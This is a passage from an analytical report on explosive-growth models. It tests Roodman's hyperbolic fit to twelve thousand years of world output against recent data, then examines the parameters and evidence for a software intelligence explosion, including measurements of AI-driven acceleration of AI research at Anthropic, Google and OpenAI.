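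In Roodman's diffusion with δ = 0, shocks give the time to reach any finite level above the starting point a power-law tail, with the same index k as the tail of the explosion time. The longest waits come from histories in which output first falls a long way, which delays reaching every higher level.

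## Fitting the model to economic history and checking the fit

Most of the figures for world output in the previous section depend on constants that Roodman estimated in 2020. To estimate these constants, he had to choose a figure for the size of the world economy in 10,000 BCE, decide how much to trust it, and find the constants that make the recorded history most likely.

### Twelve thousand years of output

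World output is population multiplied by output per person, so Roodman needed a series for each. His population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 historical atlas up to 1400, from the economist Angus Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the UN after that. Other published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but later authors often copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for ancient populations.

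Output per person is harder to estimate. Maddison estimated it for 1 CE, 1000 and various years from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman used the subsistence figure of $400 a year, and he filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The resulting series has 21 values before 1500, and in 19 of them income per person is assumed or interpolated.

The method can get the direction of a change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

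To give the old figures less influence, Roodman borrowed a scale of uncertainty from HYDE, a database built for climate modelling. It puts the margin of error in population at 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. If h is the margin written as a fraction, each observation gets a weight of

1/(1 + 2h²)

The weight is close to 1 for recent values, 0.89 for 1700, 0.47 for 1 CE and one third for 10,000 BCE. HYDE gives no probability that the true value lies within the margin, so the weights are a rough precaution.

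### Finding the constants

Roodman fitted his equation by maximum likelihood, choosing the constants that give the observed data the highest probability. The equation has an exact solution, so for any trial constants a computer can calculate the probability density of each observation given the one before it. It then adds up the weighted logarithms of these densities and adjusts the constants until the total stops rising.

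For example, output in 1700 was $397 billion. Starting from that value, and with the constants Roodman eventually preferred, the solution gives a median of about $650 billion for 1820 and a 90% range from about $400 billion to $1,160 billion. The recorded value for 1820 is $741 billion, at roughly the 65th percentile. The next step starts from this recorded value, so a plague or a lucky century counts only once, in the period when it happened, although its effects last.

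In the test on simulated histories described earlier, this method was more precise than Kremer's least squares and had almost no bias, while Kremer's overestimated the scale effect, B, by 0.019 on average. The spread of Roodman's estimates, 0.05, agrees with the standard error of 0.049 that he reports for the real data. The test made both methods look slightly better than they are, because Roodman discarded simulated histories that ended smaller than they began, on which both tend to fail.

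### Four samples and four dates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the series, two starting in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. Within each pair, one version uses every year after 1950 and the other uses only every tenth year, plus 2019. The table gives his 2020 estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last row is the growth rate that each set of constants implies at the 2019 level of output.

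| | From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | From 1 million BCE, every ten years | From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | From 10,000 BCE, every ten years (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 100 | 38 | 97 | 35 |
| Scale effect, B | 0.518 (0.028) | 0.630 (0.041) | 0.429 (0.042) | 0.552 (0.049) |
| Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | 2060 (9) | 2041 (7) | 2073 (14) | 2047 (8) |
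| Chance of never exploding, starting from 2019 | 10⁻¹³⁸ | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻¹⁵³ | 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Implied growth in 2019 | 4.9% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 7.1% |

Roodman mildly prefers the last column. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids treating humans before and after language developed as one economy. Using every tenth year excludes the business cycle, in which a good year tends to precede a worse one. The equation has no such cycle, so fitting it to yearly data could lower the estimate of B.

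The results depend heavily on the spacing of the observations, though. Switching from yearly to ten-yearly data brings the predicted explosion forward by 19 years in one pair and 26 in the other, and removes most of the evidence that recent growth has been steady. If the equation were right, the spacing would not matter, because its solution allows for gaps of any length.

The test decisively rejects exponential growth in all four samples. That is easy to do, because the exponential alternative is an economy that has grown at one constant average rate since the Stone Age. The test does not compare the equation with Hanson's series of growth modes.

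Roodman also derives an approximate link between B and the productivity of research spending, in which 2B − 1/(2B) measures how that productivity changes as technology improves. For B = 0.552 the result is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so he finds no clear sign that ideas have become harder to find over the long run. The eightfold fall in research productivity per doubling of technology, which he took from recent US data, corresponds to −3, which implies a B of only about 0.15. A forecast based on recent research productivity would therefore have much weaker acceleration than one based on the whole of history.

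### An improbable beginning

The constants in the first column gave the economy of 1 million BCE only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, which is awkward because it did take off.

Roodman offers two explanations. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. Only people in a history that took off could write papers about it, so they can infer little from their own existence about how likely takeoff was beforehand. The other is that the model leaves out too much. With a single variable, it cannot represent how population and income used to keep each other in check, which probably makes the simulated economy less stable than the real one was. It also uses the same constants before and after humans developed language.

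The second explanation looks stronger, because the 2% figure is very sensitive to the choice of data. If Roodman keeps the same starting date but uses only every tenth year after 1950, the chance of takeoff rises to 39%, even though a choice about twentieth-century data should hardly affect the prospects of early humans. The chance rises because the estimated threshold between decay and growth falls from $77 million a year to $45 million, which moves it from above the first observation, $50 million, to below it.

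That observation is little more than a guess. It relies on a population figure of 125,000, which the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. A later estimate put the population at half a million, but Roodman found that that estimate's assumptions about land area and density multiply to 9.65 million. Its author, when contacted, readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

### How much the ancient figures matter

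The ancient data are weak, which is an obvious objection to the fit. Roodman tested how much this matters by refitting the model with every value divided by e^h, and then with every value multiplied by e^h, where h is again the margin of error. This changes the 10,000 BCE figure by a factor of 2.7 but barely changes recent ones. Lowering the values reduces B to 0.492 and moves the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050. Raising them gives a B of 0.616 and a median year of 2043.

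Roodman also tried a series by the economist J. Bradford De Long, who in 1998 inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman ended his own there to compare them. The fit to De Long's series gives a B of 0.517 and a median explosion year of 2022, compared with 0.595 and 2031 for Roodman's shortened series.

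So errors of this kind change the date by a few years, or about a decade at most. But the first test moves all the ancient values in the same direction, which preserves the broad shape of the curve. Neither test would reveal an error in that shape, such as if the data showed an acceleration between 5000 BCE and 1 CE that never happened.

With data up to 2000, the model fitted to Roodman's own series put the median explosion in 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed the median by 16 years, to 2047.

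### Testing the fit step by step

The model looks best in a comparison of real history with 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations for twelve thousand years. This is weaker support than it seems, because Roodman fitted the model's constants to the same history, and the simulations spread out so widely that a single path can stay near the middle while growing faster or slower than the model predicts for centuries.

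As a stricter check, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one should not make the next more likely to be high. The two samples with yearly data fail both tests. The preferred sample fails the test of independence (p = 0.007). It passes the test of evenness, but perhaps only because 35 observations are too few to expose a problem.

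The next table shows where the trouble lies. It applies the preferred constants to each step since 1700, always starting from actual output.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Median growth under the model | Percentile of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 65 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99 |
| 1913–1940 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 1940–1950 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 28 |
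| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 96 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 92 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 67 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 43 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 34 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 34 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.6% | 22 |

Actual growth was faster than the model predicted during industrialisation and again in the 1950s and 1960s. Since then, actual growth has stayed between 3% and 4%, while the model's growth rate, which must rise with output, has kept increasing and passed actual growth in the 1980s.

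These percentiles still understate the problem, because Roodman fitted the constants to the later observations as well. He therefore repeated the test, fitting the model at each step only to the earlier observations. This moves output in 1820 from the 65th percentile to the 95th. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then include the start of the industrial revolution. All four values from 1990 onwards are at low percentiles.

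Long runs of high or low values matter for forecasting. In the equation, shocks in different periods are independent, so slow growth since the 1980s counts as bad luck, and further bad luck is no more likely than good luck. A forecast from 2019 therefore starts at 7.1% growth. If shocks persist for decades, as the percentiles suggest, recent slow growth is a reason to expect slow growth in the near future. The explosion would then come later, and its date would be less certain.

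### Continuous acceleration or a single break

Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century probably broke with the past. Ben Garfinkel went further in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the early data are too poor to establish a steady acceleration, and that the long-run pattern may mostly reflect one exceptional event, the industrial revolution.

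Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point to the strong upward bend in the logarithm of population from year 0 to 1970, and to faster-than-exponential growth in world output up to 2000. Both a smooth acceleration and a jump from slow to fast growth would produce such a bend, so the long-run curve alone cannot distinguish between them.

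At the other extreme, *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) argues that economic growth was hyperbolic throughout the last two thousand years, with no takeoff to faster growth, and that the industrial revolution did not change its path. Its main tool is a plot of the reciprocal of output, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. But this plot compresses recent history. With Roodman's figures, everything since 1820 occupies only the bottom tenth of the range since 1 CE, so a change of direction in the nineteenth century would be hard to see.

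*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) offers some support for Roodman's estimate of B. It finds that from 1 CE to 1973, population and surplus output per person both grew hyperbolically, so output rose roughly with the square of population. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before an explosion, output is inversely proportional to the square of that time. This corresponds to a B of 0.5 in Roodman's equation, close to his 0.55. But the data end just before growth in the world economy slowed.

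The best place to look for continuous acceleration is before industrialisation. These are the average growth rates in Roodman's series:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.04% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 0.07% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 0.07% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% |

Growth was certainly faster at the end than at the beginning, but the pattern is much less regular in between. Output grew about 40-fold between 4000 BCE and 1000 CE. Under the preferred constants, this should have raised the growth rate roughly ninefold, from 0.02% to 0.2%. Instead, growth in the first millennium CE was slower than in any of the four millennia before it.

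The model has difficulty with the first millennium CE. Starting from output in 1 CE, the preferred constants give less than a 1% chance that output in 1000 would be as low as Roodman's figure, and about a 16% chance that it would already have exploded. Picking out the slowest stretch after the fact exaggerates the discrepancy, and the underlying figures are poor. Even so, the figures fit Garfinkel's view at least as well as a smooth acceleration.

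Roodman replies that declaring a break whenever the data depart from the curve can explain anything. Farming also accelerated growth before the industrial revolution did, and a theory in which larger economies innovate more accounts for both accelerations. This is a fair argument that growth could speed up again, but it gives little support to a particular date. If most of the estimated B comes from one or two jumps, nobody can use it to infer when the next jump will arrive, and the 2047 date means little.

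### Growth since 2019

The years since Roodman's series ends provide a small test of the model on data he did not have. He used IMF growth rates to extend his output figures beyond 2010, so later IMF rates are comparable with his series.

World output fell by about 3% in the pandemic year 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021, and then grew by about 3.5% a year in 2022 and 2023. It grew by 3.3% in 2024, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). The IMF's October 2026 outlook puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026 and forecasts 3.4% for 2027, as Hou (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. From 2019 to 2026, output grew by about 23% in total, or 3% a year.

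Roodman's preferred constants imply 7.1% growth in 2019, more than twice the 2.9% in his data, and the implied rate rises after that. Over the seven years to 2026, the median simulated economy grows by 69%, or 7.7% a year. All four fits start too high, but the two that use yearly data are closer, at 4.4% and 4.9%.

The shortfall alone does not refute the model, because the preferred constants also imply large shocks, with annual volatility of about 10% at the 2019 level of output. The 90% range for total growth over the seven years runs from 2% to a tripling of output. The actual growth of 23% falls at about the 16th percentile, continuing the decline in the earlier table.

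The steadiness of recent growth is harder to reconcile with the model. Annual growth has stayed close to 3.5% since 2021. Even with the pandemic included, the standard deviation of the seven annual rates is less than 3 percentage points, and under the preferred constants the probability of such steady growth is well below 1%.

Restarting the preferred model from 2026 output, with the constants unchanged, moves the median explosion from 2047 to about 2051. This still assumes that growth jumps at once from 3% to about 8%. If acceleration instead resumes from the actual rate of 3%, with B still at 0.552 and no further shocks, the explosion is 1/(0.552 × 0.03) ≈ 60 years away, in the mid-2080s. With the B of 0.15 that recent research productivity would suggest, it is about 220 years away. The date depends heavily on the current growth rate, which is easy to measure but which the preferred fit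 overstates.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The demographic transition is a well-known candidate for what changed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in the loop between people and ideas to about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Capital and technology kept accumulating, but without a matching response from population they were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year.

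Roodman's equation handles such a change badly, as his fit to world population shows. The same method gave a B of 0.558, almost the same as for output. The percentiles pass the test of evenness comfortably, though not the test of independence. Yet under the fitted equation a population explosion is practically certain, with a median date of 2175, while the UN expects population to peak in the mid-2080s. The equation cannot represent people choosing smaller families, so it treats the slowdown in population growth as a run of random shocks that will end.

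Roodman also fitted the model to output per person, which might avoid the problem because it leaves population out. He did this for the world and for France, which he used as a stand-in for the leading economies because its records are unusually long. The estimates of B are much higher, at 1.70 and 0.95 respectively, and the median explosion years are 2028 and 2065. Neither fit is convincing. When the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the median history in each case explodes before 6600 BCE, because the equation cannot produce millennia of flat incomes followed by a sudden rise.

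Roodman accepts that growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts, but doubts that this shows the acceleration is over. Earlier slowdowns ended, including the flat first millennium, and a century is short in a series of this length. But the first millennium also shows that a pause could last well beyond this century. Davidson gives more weight to steady growth in near-term forecasts, because the recent data are better, and more weight to the long acceleration in longer-term forecasts.

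If the demographic explanation is right, the 2020 forecast assumes a feedback loop that stopped working more than a century ago, and output should not explode around 2047 simply because the economy is large. If AI restored the loop, as Davidson and Alexander both think it could, the historical B would be some evidence of how growth would then behave, though imperfect, since a company can add AI systems much faster than people can raise children. The date of an explosion would depend on when AI can do the work and how quickly it improves, and the twelve thousand years of output data contain no information about either.

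## Setting the parameters for AI research

Roodman's value for the scale effect, B, doesn't carry over to ε, its counterpart for AI software. B comes from a feedback loop that ran through population growth, and a company can add AI researchers much faster than a population grows. Both parameters are pure numbers, so a modeller could still set ε to Roodman's value of 0.552. If software efficiency started out doubling every 4.5 months, the model would then have it become infinite after 11.8 months. Roodman's shocks don't carry over either, because the size of past plagues, wars and recessions doesn't show how unevenly AI research advances.

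The table lists what a modeller has to set instead, with the values behind Chan and colleagues' main calculation.

| What to set | What it controls | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | The time scale: doubling the initial doubling time doubles every wait | efficiency doubles in 4.5 months |
| Returns to scale on research labour, λ | How much faster progress becomes when the research workforce grows | 1.40 |
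| Rate at which ideas get harder to find, β | How much past progress slows further progress | 1.01 |
| Automated share of research | How much of the research effort grows with the software | 100% |
| Size of shocks | How widely the possible dates spread | no shocks |

### Where the central estimates come from

With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues wanted to know when progress would be ten times as fast as today, which takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They rounded this up to nine and got

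4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 4.5 months is an estimate of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run a model, which may be falling faster. Chan and colleagues cite prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a given level of performance, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall.

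Chan and colleagues set λ and β by averaging the central estimates for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. The analysis assumes a slower pace for language models: training efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. At that pace, Chan and colleagues' nine doublings would take 29 months.

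Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, taken from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their only measure of the research's results was one number per area, the average growth rate of software efficiency. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values for the constants and gives more weight to those that fit the data. This yields a range for r even from very little data, but the range also reflects the starting assumptions, including that efficiency grew at a constant rate.

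Chan and colleagues list the three resulting 90% intervals without naming the areas, but their order appears to match Ho and Whitfill's. The last column shows the lognormal distribution fitted to each interval, as in the earlier illustration of waiting times.

| Area | 90% interval for r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% |
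| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 97% |

The interval in that illustration, 0.727 to 2.094, therefore probably describes image-recognition software. The language-model interval would have made an explosion almost certain after full automation. The 51% is probably too low, because the fitted distribution has a median of 1.01, while Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all about 1.2 or higher.

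The separate values of λ and β are less reliable than their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the data still determine r reasonably well. Even if r is well determined, the timing remains uncertain because it depends on ε, which equals β(r − 1). Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.39 but halves ε, which doubles the explosion time under the smooth law from 16.65 to 33.3 months.

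### Why existing data cannot settle r

Paper counts miss a lot of the relevant research. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea draws heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, but counting all vision papers would include many that never helped language models. The estimate of r is too low if the missing effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and too high if it grew faster.

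To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort at OpenAI directly, from its staff and its computing power. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort:

r = g_A / (m·g_K + (1 − m)·g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency, computing power and staff, and m is the weight of computing power in research. Efficiency tripled each year, while computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. In logarithms, these rates are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. Ho and Whitfill set m at 0.67, roughly the share of OpenAI's research budget spent on computing power. This gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

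This estimate depends on the assumed pace. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same formula gives 1.6, so a modeller who changes the starting pace should usually change r as well.

A more serious problem is that in a software explosion the automated workforce grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. If computing power has a weight m of two thirds in research, doubling the workforce alone raises effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the fixed chip supply multiplies r by 1 − m, or about a third, which puts all their central estimates of r below 1. In the lognormal illustration, the chance that r exceeds 1 for language models falls from 97% to 7%. An explosion remains possible only if m is below 1 − 1/r, which is 0.28 for Chan and colleagues' central estimates and about 0.47 for the language-model estimate of 1.9.

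Even this formula assumes that extra researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If every useful idea needs a large experiment to test it, progress can't outpace the supply of chips for long, however high r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, the two could replace each other fairly easily. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, the two became strong complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

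The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and could get better at it. More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. An experiment that needed half the compute of a frontier training run would still need half the compute of the next one.

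Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the historical record would add little, and propose experiments instead:

- Researchers could receive randomly chosen computing budgets. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, m would be low.
- Scaling studies could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Controlled training runs could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. If most of the progress came from data, a software explosion would be less likely, unless AI could also produce the data.

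The last two may require as much computing power as a frontier model, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter.

Another concern is the growth law itself. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would increase them by orders of magnitude. The law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. A better estimate of r would not fix this.

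### Partial automation and several kinds of research

Full automation is the easiest case to calculate, but AI research hasn't reached it. If doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of 2^f, where f is the automated share, the condition for an explosion becomes f·r > 1. With r at 1.39, AI would have to do more than 72% of the research.

This f is hard to observe. AI writes most of the approved code at Anthropic, but writing code is only part of research. The company's figure for the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a closer measure of f, and it was 26% in August 2026. If that work took no human time and people did everything else at their old speed, they would finish the whole job 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the remaining work.

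Automation can also spread beyond software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study an economy in which progress in one kind of research speeds up progress in others. They derive conditions under which automated research labour and economic output both reach infinity in finite time. Applying Jones's law to software and hardware research shows how such a condition can arise.

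With a fixed budget, the automated workforce is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of software and hardware. On a steady path, software grows at f_S·r_S times the growth rate of the workforce, and hardware at f_H·r_H times. The two can keep pace with the workforce only if these factors add up to 1. If

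f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H > 1

growth accelerates and the model explodes.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion can therefore cause one together. For illustration, suppose the returns ratio is 0.8 for software and 0.6 for hardware. Each is below the threshold of 1, but fully automating both kinds of research gives a total of 1.4, which is enough for an explosion. Automating 60% of each gives 0.84, which is not enough. The total reaches 1 when about 71% of each is automated.

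The wider economy can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. Suppose that each 4% increase in the computing work a dollar buys, from better software and hardware combined, raises output enough for companies to spend 1% more on chips. The total in the condition is then 25% higher, and the dividing line falls to 57%. This loop would be much slower than one that runs through software alone because it requires new factories.

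The condition assumes that plenty of automated work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If it can't, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors find an explosion possible in principle even in that case, if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

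### How fast AI research is moving now

Because r is so uncertain, direct measurements of the current pace have attracted much attention. The most detailed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

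METR relied mainly on an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

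Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have understated the ability of earlier Anthropic models, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, close to 2^0.8. Outsiders can't fully check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the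 evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that progress be twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

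In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, to a degree that varies by task. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Neither statement measures the pace of progress, and AI could help with every new model without making progress faster than its earlier trend.

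OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, agents were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and staff were giving them more complex tasks. Li and colleagues point out that running time doesn't measure effective research effort, let alone r. An agent that spends three days on failed experiments adds three days to the count. OpenAI also noted that computing power had increased over the same period and that people still had to steer the work.

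### Why a faster pace does not show that r exceeds 1

A feedback loop too weak to explode can still double the pace of research. Suppose that human researchers and computing power both grow at the same steady rate, and that before AI helps, software efficiency grows at a rate g₀. If AI then takes over a share f of the research, better software adds to the growth of effort. Under Jones's law, efficiency settles at a new growth rate of

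g₀/(1 − f·r)

as long as f·r is below 1. The pace doubles when f·r is one half. An r of 0.8 gives this result when AI does about 63% of the research, and an r of 1.39 gives it at 36%. With the lower r, even full automation only raises the pace to five times its old level, where it stays while computing power keeps growing at the same rate. With the higher r, growth explodes once automation passes 72%. Measuring a doubled pace does not distinguish between the two cases unless someone also measures f.

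A rising pace is also weak evidence that r is above 1. If f·r jumps from zero to one half, β is 1 and efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the pace is 1.7 times its old level after one year and 1.95 times after two. The first year looks like the start of an explosion, although growth is already approaching a constant rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the pace can rise for a year whether r is above or below 1.

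Capability measures have also sped up before without much help from AI. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, grew about threefold a year before 2024 and then about tenfold a year, which is roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The post attributes the change to companies putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of their spending. In January 2025 AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so automated research probably contributed little to the early part of this acceleration.

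More computing power can also be mistaken for feedback when estimating r. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an r of 0.96 when effort includes computing power. If effort includes only staff, the same data give 1.29, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of staff (1.1/0.85). This higher estimate attributes to researchers alone improvements that extra chips helped them find, and it predicts an explosion that the fuller calculation does not.

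Some of these improvements also help more when training uses more computing power. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Historical estimates of r come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they may be too high for a period when it doesn't.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But companies also use compute to test ideas before they train the final model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. He uses an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much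 labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

That estimate depends on how much Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. His correction is still important for calibration, because an explosion driven by software alone has to continue with a fixed stock of chips. If half of the present acceleration comes from additional chips, a model that attributes all of it to software feedback will overestimate r.

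### Estimating the size of shocks

All these estimates concern the average path. Modellers have almost no evidence about the spread around it, since nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement. The unevenness of past capability growth gives some indication of that size, because a few large improvements make growth more uneven than many small ones do.

In the jump model with equal improvements, each improvement raises ln A by ln(1 + h). If n improvements arrive in a quarter on average, the growth of ln A over the quarter has mean n·ln(1 + h) and variance n·(ln(1 + h))². Dividing the variance by the mean gives ln(1 + h), so the size of the improvements can be estimated without counting them. This holds approximately over periods short enough for the arrival rate to stay nearly constant. When improvements differ in size, the ratio is an average weighted towards the larger ones. For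 a diffusion model, dividing the variance by the length of the period gives σ², with A set to 1 at the start.

Suppose efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so ln A grows by an average of 0.46 per quarter. If this quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 0.21, the ratio of its variance to its mean would be 0.21²/0.46, or about 0.096, which corresponds to improvements of about 10%.

Real benchmark scores contain measurement error, which adds to the variance of measured growth and makes improvements look larger than they are. An error in one score raises one period's growth and lowers the next, or the reverse, so a modeller can partly correct for it by adding twice the covariance of successive growth figures to their variance. Companies also save up improvements and release them together in a new model, so a public series may reflect release schedules more than research. Even without these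 problems, two years of quarterly data contain only eight growth figures, so the estimated variance would have a standard error of about half its value.

A change in the trend can also be mistaken for a large shock. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four capability measures and tests how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A modeller who fits one straight line to the whole period will count part of that acceleration as noise, and one who fits a hyperbola may mistake the effect of a single new method for feedback that will continue.

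Larger improvements also make acceleration harder to recognise. Li and colleagues work out how many improvements an observer must see to tell a constant arrival rate from an accelerating one, with a 5% chance of error either way. For small values of ε·ln(1 + h), the answer is approximately

3.19 × (ε·ln(1 + h))^(−2/3)

The table applies this formula to their example, where ε is 0.39. The figures for 100% improvements are rough because the formula is most accurate for small improvements.

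| Gain from each improvement | Standard deviation of quarterly growth in ln A | Improvements needed | Average time until they have arrived | Mean explosion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 129 | 6.6 months | 16.7 months |
| 10% | 0.21 | 29 | 11.2 months | 17.0 months |
| 100% | 0.57 | 8 | 16.8 months | 19.0 months |

The observer in this calculation sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows both the initial rate of improvement and how much each improvement would raise that rate if progress were accelerating. Even so, if each improvement doubles capability, the evidence becomes strong enough only about two months before the average date of the explosion.

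## Delays and limits that end the acceleration

The explosion dates in earlier sections come from models with no minimum time between improvements. In the jump model, when each improvement doubles capability, the average time for an improvement is 4.5 months at first and about four minutes after 40 doublings. In those four minutes, AI researchers would have to think of the improvement, test it and put it to work. Ord shows that if this work has a minimum duration, however short, capability can't reach infinity at a finite date.

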